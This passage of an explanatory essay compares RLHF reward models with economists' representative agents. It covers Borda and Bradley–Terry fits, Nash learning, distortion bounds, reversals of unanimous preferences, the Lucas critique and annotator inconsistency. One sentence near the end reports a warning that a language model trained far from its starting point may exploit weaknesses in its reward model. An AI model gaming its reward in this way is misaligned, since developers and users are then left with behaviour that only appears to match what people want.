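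In the three-group cycle, the same excess loss can be agreement cost or embedding loss, depending on which responses the embedding distinguishes. If it distinguishes all three, there is no embedding loss. The best reward is flat, and its excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison (in natural logarithms) is all agreement cost. Now suppose the embedding cannot distinguish A from C. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B, and C wins one third, so together they win half. A flat reward reproduces this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the entire excess loss, still about 0.057, is embedding loss.

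Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi, and comparisons of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). As they made the embeddings larger, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. They prove that lower limits on the two parts move in opposite directions, but this does not imply that the total must rise. A more detailed embedding cannot worsen the best achievable fit, because the score need not depend on the added detail. Where the total did rise, the cause must have been limited data, imperfect training or a restriction on the scores.

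The decomposition is relevant to Kirman's objection that a poor fit does not show which assumption has failed, because it separates two possible causes, a crude representation and real conflict between people. Using it requires good estimates of the win rates for individual pairs of responses, but developers rarely collect enough comparisons of the same pair to estimate them directly.

### A game between two policies

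Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does without scores. It estimates how often people prefer each response to each alternative and uses these win rates as the payoffs in a game. Two policies each produce a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random annotator prefers its response. Training looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its worst opponent π′:

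max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The game is the same for both players, so the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. Developers approach it through self-play, training the policy against versions of itself. For a single prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. It picks the winner at random, with probabilities that no other lottery can beat on average.

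In the three-group cycle, a policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its contests to one that always gave C. The solution instead gives each response a third of the time. If the majorities differ in size, the probabilities differ too. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 80%. The solution then gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Halpern and colleagues observe that the training target now reflects the unresolved disagreement. By contrast, a flat reward preserves whatever proportions the original model had. If that model gave A nine times out of ten, the trained model would too.

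Keeping the pairwise data does not necessarily protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash solution mixes responses only if no single response beats each of the others by a majority. A response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative would therefore get all the probability. For the five annotators, Nash learning would always give C, which two of them rank last, while the Borda fit favours A, which nobody ranks last. Liu and colleagues argue that such majority winners become rare as the number of responses grows, but this argument also relies on rankings being independent and random.

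### Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

Borda's rule and Nash learning both use pooled win rates, which are not enough to identify the response with the highest average utility. This matters to a developer who would accept either method as long as the resulting model served people well on average.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, and 30% prefer B to A by 4 units, with each person choosing according to the logistic formula. Someone in the larger group picks A with a probability of σ(1), or about 73%. Someone in the smaller group picks A with a probability of σ(−4), or about 2%. Overall, A wins

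0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517,

or about 52% of comparisons. The average difference in utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B is better on average. Both the Borda fit and Nash learning would choose A.

The logistic curve flattens out, so the smaller group, which already picks B 98% of the time, could barely change its choices even if B mattered ten times as much to its members. Even unlimited data of this kind would not help, because a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.07 units would also choose A about 52% of the time, and in that population A really is better on average. Halpern and colleagues note that this ambiguity arises with any formula in which choice probabilities are not a straight-line function of utility differences.

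It would help to ask the same person more than once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repetitions are necessary. If a person picks A with probability p, the logistic formula implies that their difference in utility is

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …,

where q = 1 − p. The chance that k independent answers all favour A is pᵏ, so d answers from each person are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. The terms left out shrink exponentially as d grows. In the 70–30 example, stopping after one, two, three or four terms still favours A on average, and five terms favour B by a narrow margin.

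In general, the number of answers needed from each person grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. A simpler procedure, which estimates each person's utilities in the standard way and averages them, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed.

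Existing data contain few repetitions. In early 2024, a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user. Aiyer and Shao also assume that repeated answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two responses five times will probably remember their earlier answer, so the repetitions will add little information.

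*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long people take to choose, since a quick answer may indicate a strong preference. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If this is false, it could misclassify a cautious person as indifferent.

All these calculations measure the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses. A decisive person with mild preferences and a hesitant person with strong ones can give the same answers. Putting their preferences on one scale requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, which comparisons alone cannot confirm.

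### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They let each person's utility for a response range from 0 to 1, and assume that a person chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β is the same for everyone. A larger β makes choices less random. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

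When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2)·(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. The proof uses a population in which the comparisons carry no information. For example, suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 4.6, the strong preference of the few and the weak preference of the many cancel out, and A wins half its contests. So does every other response. The average utility of A is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but a developer who saw only the comparisons could do no better than guess which response was A.

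The table gives the worst-case distortion at β = 4.6. The first column of results covers methods that can move any distance from the original language model, and the second covers training that must stay close to it.

| Method | No limit on distance | Limited distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Between 2.34 and 4.69 | Can grow exponentially with β |

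Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, and the proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓ·v), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The right-hand side is linear in u and v, so averaging over people replaces them with their average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. When u refers to the Nash policy and v to that best policy, the average of the left-hand side cannot be negative, so the average of u must be at least 4ℓ times the average of v. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β). This guarantee covers the population as a whole but, according to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), does not extend to subgroups.

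For RLHF without a limit on distance, Gölz and colleagues used a similar argument twice to get an upper bound of D(β)², or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), Alipour and Goyal lowered the bound to 2·D(β), which gives the 4.69 in the table. So RLHF's guarantee in this setting is at most twice as bad as the best one available.

The exponential result for limited distance comes from an unusual example. Suppose 4% of people value B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while the other 96% value C at 1, A at about 0.22 and B at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which usually wins. At β = 4.6, B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.9% against 4.6%), so B gets a higher reward than A, although A wins 70% of direct comparisons with B. Suppose also that the original model almost never produces C and training cannot move far enough from that model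 to change this. The developer can then only choose between A and B, and RLHF selects B, whose average utility is about a fifth of A's. At β = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to make RLHF select B, and A's average utility is then about 500 times B's. If the developer can also choose which pairs to compare in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit.

Worst-case bounds like these are most informative when they are low. Under its assumptions, Nash learning cannot do worse than 2.34 at β = 4.6, whatever people want. A high bound for RLHF shows only that it would serve some population badly, not how much average utility is lost in ordinary training, where annotators may agree about most prompts. A ratio can also make a modest loss look large. In the example with 19% of people, the loss is about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

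In other ways, the bounds may be too optimistic about real systems. They assume unlimited comparisons, treat each prompt separately and allow a policy to mix responses in any proportions. Real models must generalize from a few comparisons to prompts that no annotator has seen, which can introduce errors that the bounds leave out.

The exponential example also requires the developer to compare responses that the original model rarely produces, but developers often take the responses they compare from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be in that case.

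## When the stand-in prefers what everyone it represents rejects

Kirman's third objection is that a representative agent can match a population's total purchases yet prefer situation A to situation B when every member prefers B. Choosing A would then benefit nobody, whereas a choice that lowers average utility usually still benefits some people. The agent's preference violates the unanimity (or Pareto) condition, which requires a ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. A reward model can violate the same condition, but for a different reason.

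### Kirman's figure

Kirman illustrates the problem with a drawing of two people, two goods and two budgets. The two people have identical budget lines in each situation, and the line in the first situation crosses the line in the second. Each person reaches a higher indifference curve in the second situation, so both prefer it. Together they buy basket y in the first situation and basket x in the second. Kirman then draws the indifference curves of a single consumer who would make the same purchases with the pair's combined money. Basket x lies below this consumer's curve through y, so the consumer prefers the first situation.

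This is possible because the single consumer cannot afford either total under the budget where it buys the other. It never rejects one total for the other, so these two choices do not show which it prefers. But the figure matches the pair's purchases under only two budgets. A true representative must match them at every price and income, and its choices at the prices in between determine how it ranks the two situations.

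### Jerison's examples

Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example of such a disagreement in 1984, with two people who have fixed shares of total income and nearly Cobb–Douglas preferences. The disagreement was so small that a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have made the representative agree with the people it represented. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997), Jerison constructed an example with a large disagreement.

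Two people, Cara and Dev, each have an income of 1, and two goods each cost 1. The price of good 1 then doubles. Cara has Cobb–Douglas preferences and spends about 81% of her income on good 1. Dev always buys three units of good 1 for every unit of good 2. Jerison chose these numbers so that both need exactly 75% more income to be as well off as before. Both have homothetic preferences and fixed income shares, so Eisenberg's theorem guarantees a representative consumer, which also needs 75% more income.

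Jerison next changes how Cara and Dev behave when they are worse off than at the start. They now cut their purchases of good 1 steeply as soon as they fall below their initial level of satisfaction. At or above that level they buy the same things as before, so each still needs 75% more income. The representative's requirement changes a great deal, because it depends on what the pair would buy if both received the same compensation. If m is the income that keeps the representative equally satisfied when good 1 costs p, then

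dm/dp = x(m, p),

where x is the average amount of good 1 that Cara and Dev buy when each has an income of m. At the start, Cara buys 0.81 units and Dev buys 0.75, so m rises at a rate of 0.78. This is slightly too little for Cara. She falls below her initial level of satisfaction and buys much less of good 1, which lowers the average and slows the rise in m. Soon m is too low for Dev as well. Once both buy very little of good 1, further increases in its price require almost no compensation. When the price reaches 2, the representative has needed only 12% more income.

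Suppose the price doubles and both incomes rise by 40%. Cara and Dev are worse off, since they needed a 75% rise to be as well off as before, but the representative is better off. It still correctly predicts their total purchases at every price and income.

But Cara and Dev behave strangely. They almost stop buying a good when they become slightly poorer, and the example involves a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. A later version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* reports that small changes in people's preferences removed this inconsistency in earlier examples. Large inconsistencies can survive such changes, but only if some good is a Giffen good for the representative.

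Jerison also limits how large the disagreement can be. If a Cobb–Douglas representative spends half its income on each of two goods and one price doubles, it needs 41% more income to stay as well off as before. With 50% more, the population could buy its old total basket at the new prices, so at least one person could afford their own old basket. People therefore cannot all need more than 50%, and a 50% increase would leave total income only about 6% above what the representative requires.

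Macroeconomic models usually assume homothetic preferences of this general kind. In Lucas's 1987 example, the representative household would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise its consumption growth from 3% to 6% a year. Jerison asked whether the people it represents might not share this strong taste for growth. In examples he built that appear close to the worst possible, the compensation the people needed exceeded the representative's by less than 3.4%. Kirman's objection is correct in principle but matters little for these models. The more common problem is a policy that helps some people and hurts others.

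A representative cannot contradict a unanimous preference if a planner redistributes income after every price change to maximize a fixed measure of social welfare. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a representative can also exist when the distribution of income is not optimal by any such measure, so economists cannot assume that the representative's preferences measure welfare.

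### How a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

If each response has its own score, an ideal Bradley–Terry fit always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A does at least as well as B against every other response. A also beats B directly, so it has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward.

This guarantee can fail when the scores depend on shared parameters, as they do in real reward models. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers, or features, in a response's embedding:

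r(y) = θ₁·f₁(y) + θ₂·f₂(y) + …

The features f are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θ. Ge and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of other convex losses, can give response A a lower reward than response B when every annotator prefers A. This can happen even if training uses every annotator's complete ranking and each ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

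Their proof uses six responses with two features each. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected. The table shows a version that works. Two thirds of the annotators give the features weights of 1 and 4, and the other third give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Value to the larger group | Value to the smaller group | Fitted reward |
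|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The two groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders, so among these three options, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by two to one. The scores that best fit these results are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Weights of 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second produce exactly these scores, so the fit doesn't use the second feature.

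Adding the near-copies A′, B′ and C′ moves the best weights only slightly, to about 0.42 and 0.09. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the larger group because it has more of the second feature and the smaller group because it has less of the first. But the fitted reward gives much more weight to the first feature than to the second, so C′ scores below C. To reverse this, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would correct one pair of nearly identical responses but worsen the overall fit to the fourteen pairs on which the groups disagree.

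Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the limited size of the weights to a budget. If the annotators all agreed, training could keep increasing the weights until the scores matched every comparison. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss heavily penalizes a large gap between the two scores, whichever response scores higher, because some annotators chose the other one. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or whose responses have very different features, have the most influence on the weights, and a unanimous preference between two similar responses may have hardly any.

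Hollender and Kraiczy also give an example with one annotator and an explicit limit on the size of the weights, and the fitted reward still reverses one of that annotator's preferences. Any limit on the weights can therefore cause this failure, even without merging many people into one.

A more flexible reward function does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are suitably limited. For polynomials of degree d, the proof needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 112 when d is 10. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Like the original theorem, these proofs rely on carefully placed responses and do not show that failures are common.

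### Where the parallel holds

In both failures, the stand-in ranks A above B although everyone prefers B. Differences between people also matter in both. If all consumers have the same preferences and income, their representative agrees with them. If all annotators agree, the training data contain no conflicting choices to limit the weights.

The causes have little in common. In Jerison's example, a price change alters what people can afford, and their purchases respond unusually to income. Neither applies when annotators compare responses. The reward model goes wrong because one set of weights has to fit every comparison, whereas Jerison's representative has no such restriction and fits total demand perfectly.

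This difference affects whether anyone can detect the error. Cara and Dev choose only what to buy in each situation, never which situation to be in, so their total purchases contain no evidence that the representative ranks the situations wrongly. In Ge and colleagues' example, C′ beats C every time in the training data. A reward model that reproduced the pooled choices exactly would rank the pair correctly, and a developer who has several annotators' judgments of each pair can look for reversals. The economic case more closely matches responses that no annotator has compared, because a reward model could reverse a unanimous preference between them without contradicting any recorded choice.

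Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but argue that a method that violates the unanimity condition ignores the strongest possible sign of agreement. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

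### Measured failures and proposed repairs

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often this happens in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people to deliberate on. Five people ranked four statements on each question. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time, converted each statement and its question into 768 features, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and about 23% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous.

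The 2.24% comes from a small panel and a simple model. Five people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in sixteen, so some of the unanimous preferences may be due to chance. The researchers also counted reversals among the same comparisons they had used to fit the model, so the figure doesn't measure how often reversals occur with new responses. Many developers train the features along with the weights, which makes the reward model more flexible. No one appears to have published how often such models reverse unanimous preferences.

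Replacing split votes with the majority's choice before training does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the winner of each majority contest can violate unanimity. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top down, choosing for each place the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The number of optimization problems this requires can grow with the square of the number of responses. The method also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, and without this assumption it may produce no ranking. Combining two groups can also change the ranking, even if the method would give each group the same one separately.

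Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference. This works for any set of rankings, but the corrections exist only for responses in the training data. A developer has to drop them to score new responses, and reversals can then reappear. Without the corrections, two versions of the method reversed 0.65% and 0.44% of unanimous preferences on the Habermas Machine data. Both ran faster than the Bradley–Terry fit. The main burden is collecting the data, because the method needs several people's judgments of the same pair to establish that they agree.

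Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training and change the comparisons. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new data, especially with hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

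## How the stand-in changes when policy or data change

Kirman's second objection is that a representative agent may reproduce a population's choices exactly under the conditions in which economists observed them, but not after a policy change. A new tax or regulation affects some people more than others, so economists may then need a different representative agent for the same population.

### A subsidy and a limit on borrowing

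Kirman cites an example by John Geweke (1985) in which the representative-agent approach miscalculates the effects of a subsidy to production. To see how this can happen, suppose an industry has two firms, each selling 50 units at a price of 1. The first always makes 50 units, and the second makes 50·p² units at a price of p. An economist who had seen only small price changes could represent the pair by one firm that makes 100·p units. At a price of 1.1, this firm makes 110 units, while the real firms together make 110.5.

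The government then introduces a subsidy that raises the price firms receive to 1.5. The representative firm makes 150 units, but the real firms together make 162.5. A 1% rise in price now increases total output by about 1.4%, compared with 1% near the old price, because the more responsive firm accounts for 69% of output instead of half. Matching the real firms now takes a different representative firm, even though neither of them has changed how it responds to price.

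Kirman's other example is margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Suppose a bold investor has 40 and wants shares worth 70, while a cautious one has 60 and wants shares worth 30. The bold investor borrows 30 from the cautious one. Their representative has 100, holds shares worth 100 and owes nothing, because the loan cancels out in the total. A new rule then requires investors to pay for at least 80% of their shares with their own money. The representative already complies, so the model predicts no change. But the bold investor can now hold shares worth only 50, and prices must fall until someone is willing to hold the rest.

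Kupiec and Sharpe (1991), in *Animal Spirits, Margin Requirements, and Stock Price Volatility*, modelled a market where investors differ in their tolerance for risk and the mix of investors changes between generations. They found that a margin requirement could make share prices more or less volatile, depending on why the average tolerance changes. Kupiec (1997), in *Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity*, reviewed the research and found no undisputed evidence that margin requirements control volatility. This is consistent with an effect that can go either way, but it does not test the 1991 model's explanation for it.

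Macroeconomists sometimes construct a household whose best choice at current prices matches what the nation as a whole chooses. Kirman objects that a match at one set of prices gives no reason to expect a match after a policy change.

### The Lucas critique applied to its own remedy

Lucas objected that the supposedly fixed numbers in forecasting models change with policy. Economists responded by replacing them with the tastes of a representative household, which they expected to stay the same. But these tastes are also a summary, and they depend on how wealth and earning power are distributed, which policy can change. Geweke warned in 1985 that evaluating policies with national totals presumes that the way individuals add up is "structural with respect to the policy intervention". Altissimo, Siviero and Terlizzese built on his work in *How Deep are the Deep Parameters?* (2002), showing that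 a representative agent's estimated parameters depend on policy when people differ, so Lucas's objection applies to the representative agent too.

Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, measured how much this could matter. They simulated an economy in which all households have the same tastes but differ in productivity and wealth. Each household works full time or not at all, can borrow only up to a limit, and cannot insure against a fall in earnings. They chose the parameters to resemble the United States, with 1984 taxes as the starting point. They then estimated a representative household from total output, consumption and employment, as an economist with only national statistics would.

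The estimated elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage by which hours rise when pay rises by 1%, was 2.14 under the original policy. It was 1.44 after a cut in the labour tax from 29% to 22%, and 3.58 after an increase in transfers to households from 36% to 50% of government spending. Each household's own preferences stayed the same throughout, with a corresponding elasticity of 0.4.

The representative's elasticity depends on how many households are close to indifferent between working and not working. That number fell when the tax cut raised employment from 60% to 64%, and rose when the transfers lowered employment to 57%.

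The table compares predictions from the original estimates with results in the simulated economy. All figures are long-run percentage changes, and the ranges cover 90% of the uncertainty about the estimates. Welfare is the change in everyone's consumption that would be as good or bad, on average, as the policy change.

| New policy | Hours, predicted | Hours, simulated | Welfare, predicted | Welfare, simulated |
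|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tax cut | 3.0 to 3.2 | 6.1 | 6.6 to 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Capital tax rise | −0.3 | −0.2 | −3.5 to −3.3 | −2.6 |
| More transfers | −3.2 to −3.0 | −5.5 | 3.1 to 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Taxes and transfers of 1960 | 5.2 to 5.5 | 9.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −3.1 |

The representative-household model predicts only about half of the increase in hours worked after the labour tax cut. It also ranks that cut best for welfare and the capital tax rise worst, whereas in the simulated economy more transfers are best and the 1960 policy is worst. Transfers help more than predicted because they partly insure households against bad luck, a benefit the model leaves out.

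Chang and colleagues widened the ranges to allow for shifts in the estimates. For the labour tax cut and the transfers, the wider ranges included the correct changes in output and consumption but still excluded those in hours and welfare.

The estimates were stable in some cases. The rise in the capital tax from 35% to 47% barely affected employment, and the elasticity moved only to 2.23. When the researchers let households choose their hours freely, the elasticity stayed at 0.37 or 0.38 under each policy they tried. They also cite a study of monetary policy by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi (2009), in which some parameters shifted but the simplified model still yielded good policy recommendations.

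The "real" economy in this test is itself a model, so the errors show what could happen in an economy like that of the United States rather than measuring past mistakes. A later version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters* (2011), published as a journal article in 2013, reports the same finding and concludes that economists should recognize that such parameters may change with policy.

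### How the choice of comparisons changes a reward model

A reward model summarizes annotators' preferences over the responses developers asked them to compare. An ideal Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, which depends on the other responses each one is compared with. Changing those comparisons can reverse the ranking even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

Suppose a user asks what dose of a painkiller is safe. Response A gives the dose, B gives the dose with a long warning, and C declines to answer. 70% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 30% rank them B, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.70. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C, an average of 0.65, so A ranks first.

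Now add C′, a second refusal in slightly different words, which everyone ranks next to C. A still wins 70% of its comparisons. B has gained another opponent that it always beats, and its score rises to

(0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.77.

Adding one paraphrase of the refusal, an answer nobody ranks first, therefore changes the answer the developer trains the model to give from A to B. If annotators split evenly between the two refusals, the Bradley–Terry fit goes from a lead of 0.16 for A to a lead of 0.27 for B.

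Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies are common because developers sample responses from a language model, which tends to produce a few answers in many wordings. Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder to recognize, so the number that remain may depend more on how developers sampled and filtered the responses than on what people want.

The ranking also depends on the mix of annotators. Without C′, response A leads only if its supporters make up more than two thirds of the annotators. If they made up 65%, A would score 0.65 and B 0.675.

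Ariel Procaccia and co-authors proposed a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It places each response in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Training multiplies the loss for each pair by w(y)·w(y′) and adds a small penalty on large scores. In the example, the two refusals, C and C′, would lie close together and divide one region between them. If A, B and the pair of refusals each have a third of the space, B's weighted average is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 again, and A stays ahead.

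Procaccia and co-authors prove that the effect of adding a copy on the scores then approaches zero as the copy gets closer to the original, provided that people's preferences change gradually between similar responses. This guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two answers that recommend 50 and 500 milligrams are almost identical as text, but annotators may judge them very differently. Preferences then change abruptly between responses measured as similar, so the guarantee does not apply.

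Nash learning would choose A with or without C′, because A beats every other response by a majority. Adding exact copies doesn't affect it either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change its solution, no matter how close they are.

Training also changes the mix of responses. A reward model usually learns from the outputs of an earlier language model, and training then makes other outputs more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a language model that moves too far from its starting point may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This is the closest parallel to a change in government policy, because developers use the stand-in to change the model's behaviour, and the new behaviour may lie outside the conditions in which they fitted the stand-in.

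### Excess smoothness and the joint-hypothesis problem

Kirman's consumption puzzle is based on the permanent income hypothesis, which holds that households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. If a household's income rises permanently by 100 a year, it spends about 100 more each year. If it receives 100 only once and the interest rate is 5%, it spends only the interest, about 5 more a year. Changes in US labour income appear to be lasting, so a single household that followed the hypothesis would adjust its spending by about as much as its income changed. National consumption changes much less than that, a pattern economists call excess smoothness.

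Some economists kept the single household and changed what they assumed it believed about its income. If it thinks that slightly less than half of each increase in income will last, it spends 50 more when its income rises by 100. Danny Quah pointed out in 1990 that some division of income changes into lasting and temporary parts can always reconcile the data with the permanent income hypothesis. But the division is arbitrary unless there is evidence that people see their income this way.

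Clarida's model keeps the hypothesis but replaces the single household with people who differ only in age. A calculation that ignores interest shows why age could matter. If a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old will both work until 65 and live until 85, and each gets a permanent pay rise of 100 a year, the 25-year-old would receive it in 40 of the next 60 years and could spend 67 more each year. The 60-year-old would receive it in only 5 of the next 25 years and could spend 20 more each year. Their total spending rises by much less than their total income, although both follow the hypothesis exactly.

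A test that uses national totals therefore checks both the hypothesis and the assumption of a single household, and a failure does not show which is wrong. Kirman reports that Lawrence Summers raised this joint-hypothesis problem against a well-known study by Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton, which had rejected a particular relationship between consumption and asset prices. Hansen and Singleton may have rejected only the assumption of one household with a particular kind of utility function.

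Combining people's behaviour can also make it look more complicated than it is, as Marco Lippi showed for consumption in the United Kingdom. Suppose a shock changes every household's spending by the same amount, and the effect then shrinks by 10% each quarter for half the households and by 90% for the rest. The total effect falls by 50% in the first quarter, 18% in the second and 11% in the third. An economist who modelled them all as a single household would have to assume that its spending depends on many past quarters, although each real household's spending depends only on the previous quarter.

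A model can also pass a test when its assumption of a single household is wrong. In Chang and colleagues' simulation, the totals favoured the representative-household model over a more flexible statistical model by odds of about ten billion to one. The representative-household model fit the totals partly by using random shifts in the household's tastes, which accounted for nearly half of the variation in hours worked in the largest sample, even though the simulated economy contained no such shifts. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* similarly found that a stand-in household could explain simulated data of this kind only if its tastes were unstable or broke the usual assumption of diminishing returns.

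### When annotators' disagreement is noise

Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish a group in which 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B from one in which each person picks A 70% of the time, but asking everyone the same question twice could. Everyone in the first group would give the same answer both times, while only 58% of the second group would (0.7² + 0.3²), if each person's two answers were independent.

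In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for pairs of identical or very similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people from many countries rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

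Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude, where the person has no preference and answers anyway.
- A constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A measurement artifact, such as a misread question.
- A genuine preference.

Researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items in PRISM. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures describe only cases that were already inconsistent, and the classification relied partly on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people any reason to have a preference.

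In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

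Annotators can be consistent and still be answering different questions. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They would still disagree however many times they were asked, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy is a clearer question rather than a separate reward model for each person.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that developers can also mistake valid alternatives for noise. Their example is Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three responses and three judges per prompt. For 79% of prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two judges, so choosing a single winner would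 discard an answer with majority support.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%, and accepting responses at random at this rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some of them defend a discarded response from a coherent local or cultural point of view. Unlike a direct comparison, the study's format also can't show when two responses are both acceptable but everyone prefers the same one.

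### Transfer to new people and new uses

If the economic precedent holds, a single reward model will transfer poorly to populations and uses that differ from those in its training data. Halpern and colleagues identify three such transfers that developers rely on: from the responses annotators judged to new responses, from the developers' prompts to new prompts, and from annotators to a wider population of users.

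Some evidence supports the prediction. Chua and colleagues cite *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2026), which found that the demographic mix of annotators and how their disagreements are handled can change the trained model's behavior. They also cite 2024 work in which multilingual models gave answers closer to English-speaking cultures even when asked in other languages, a tendency that could increase after RLHF-type training. The models' original training text may explain part of this tendency, so it is not clean evidence about reward models.

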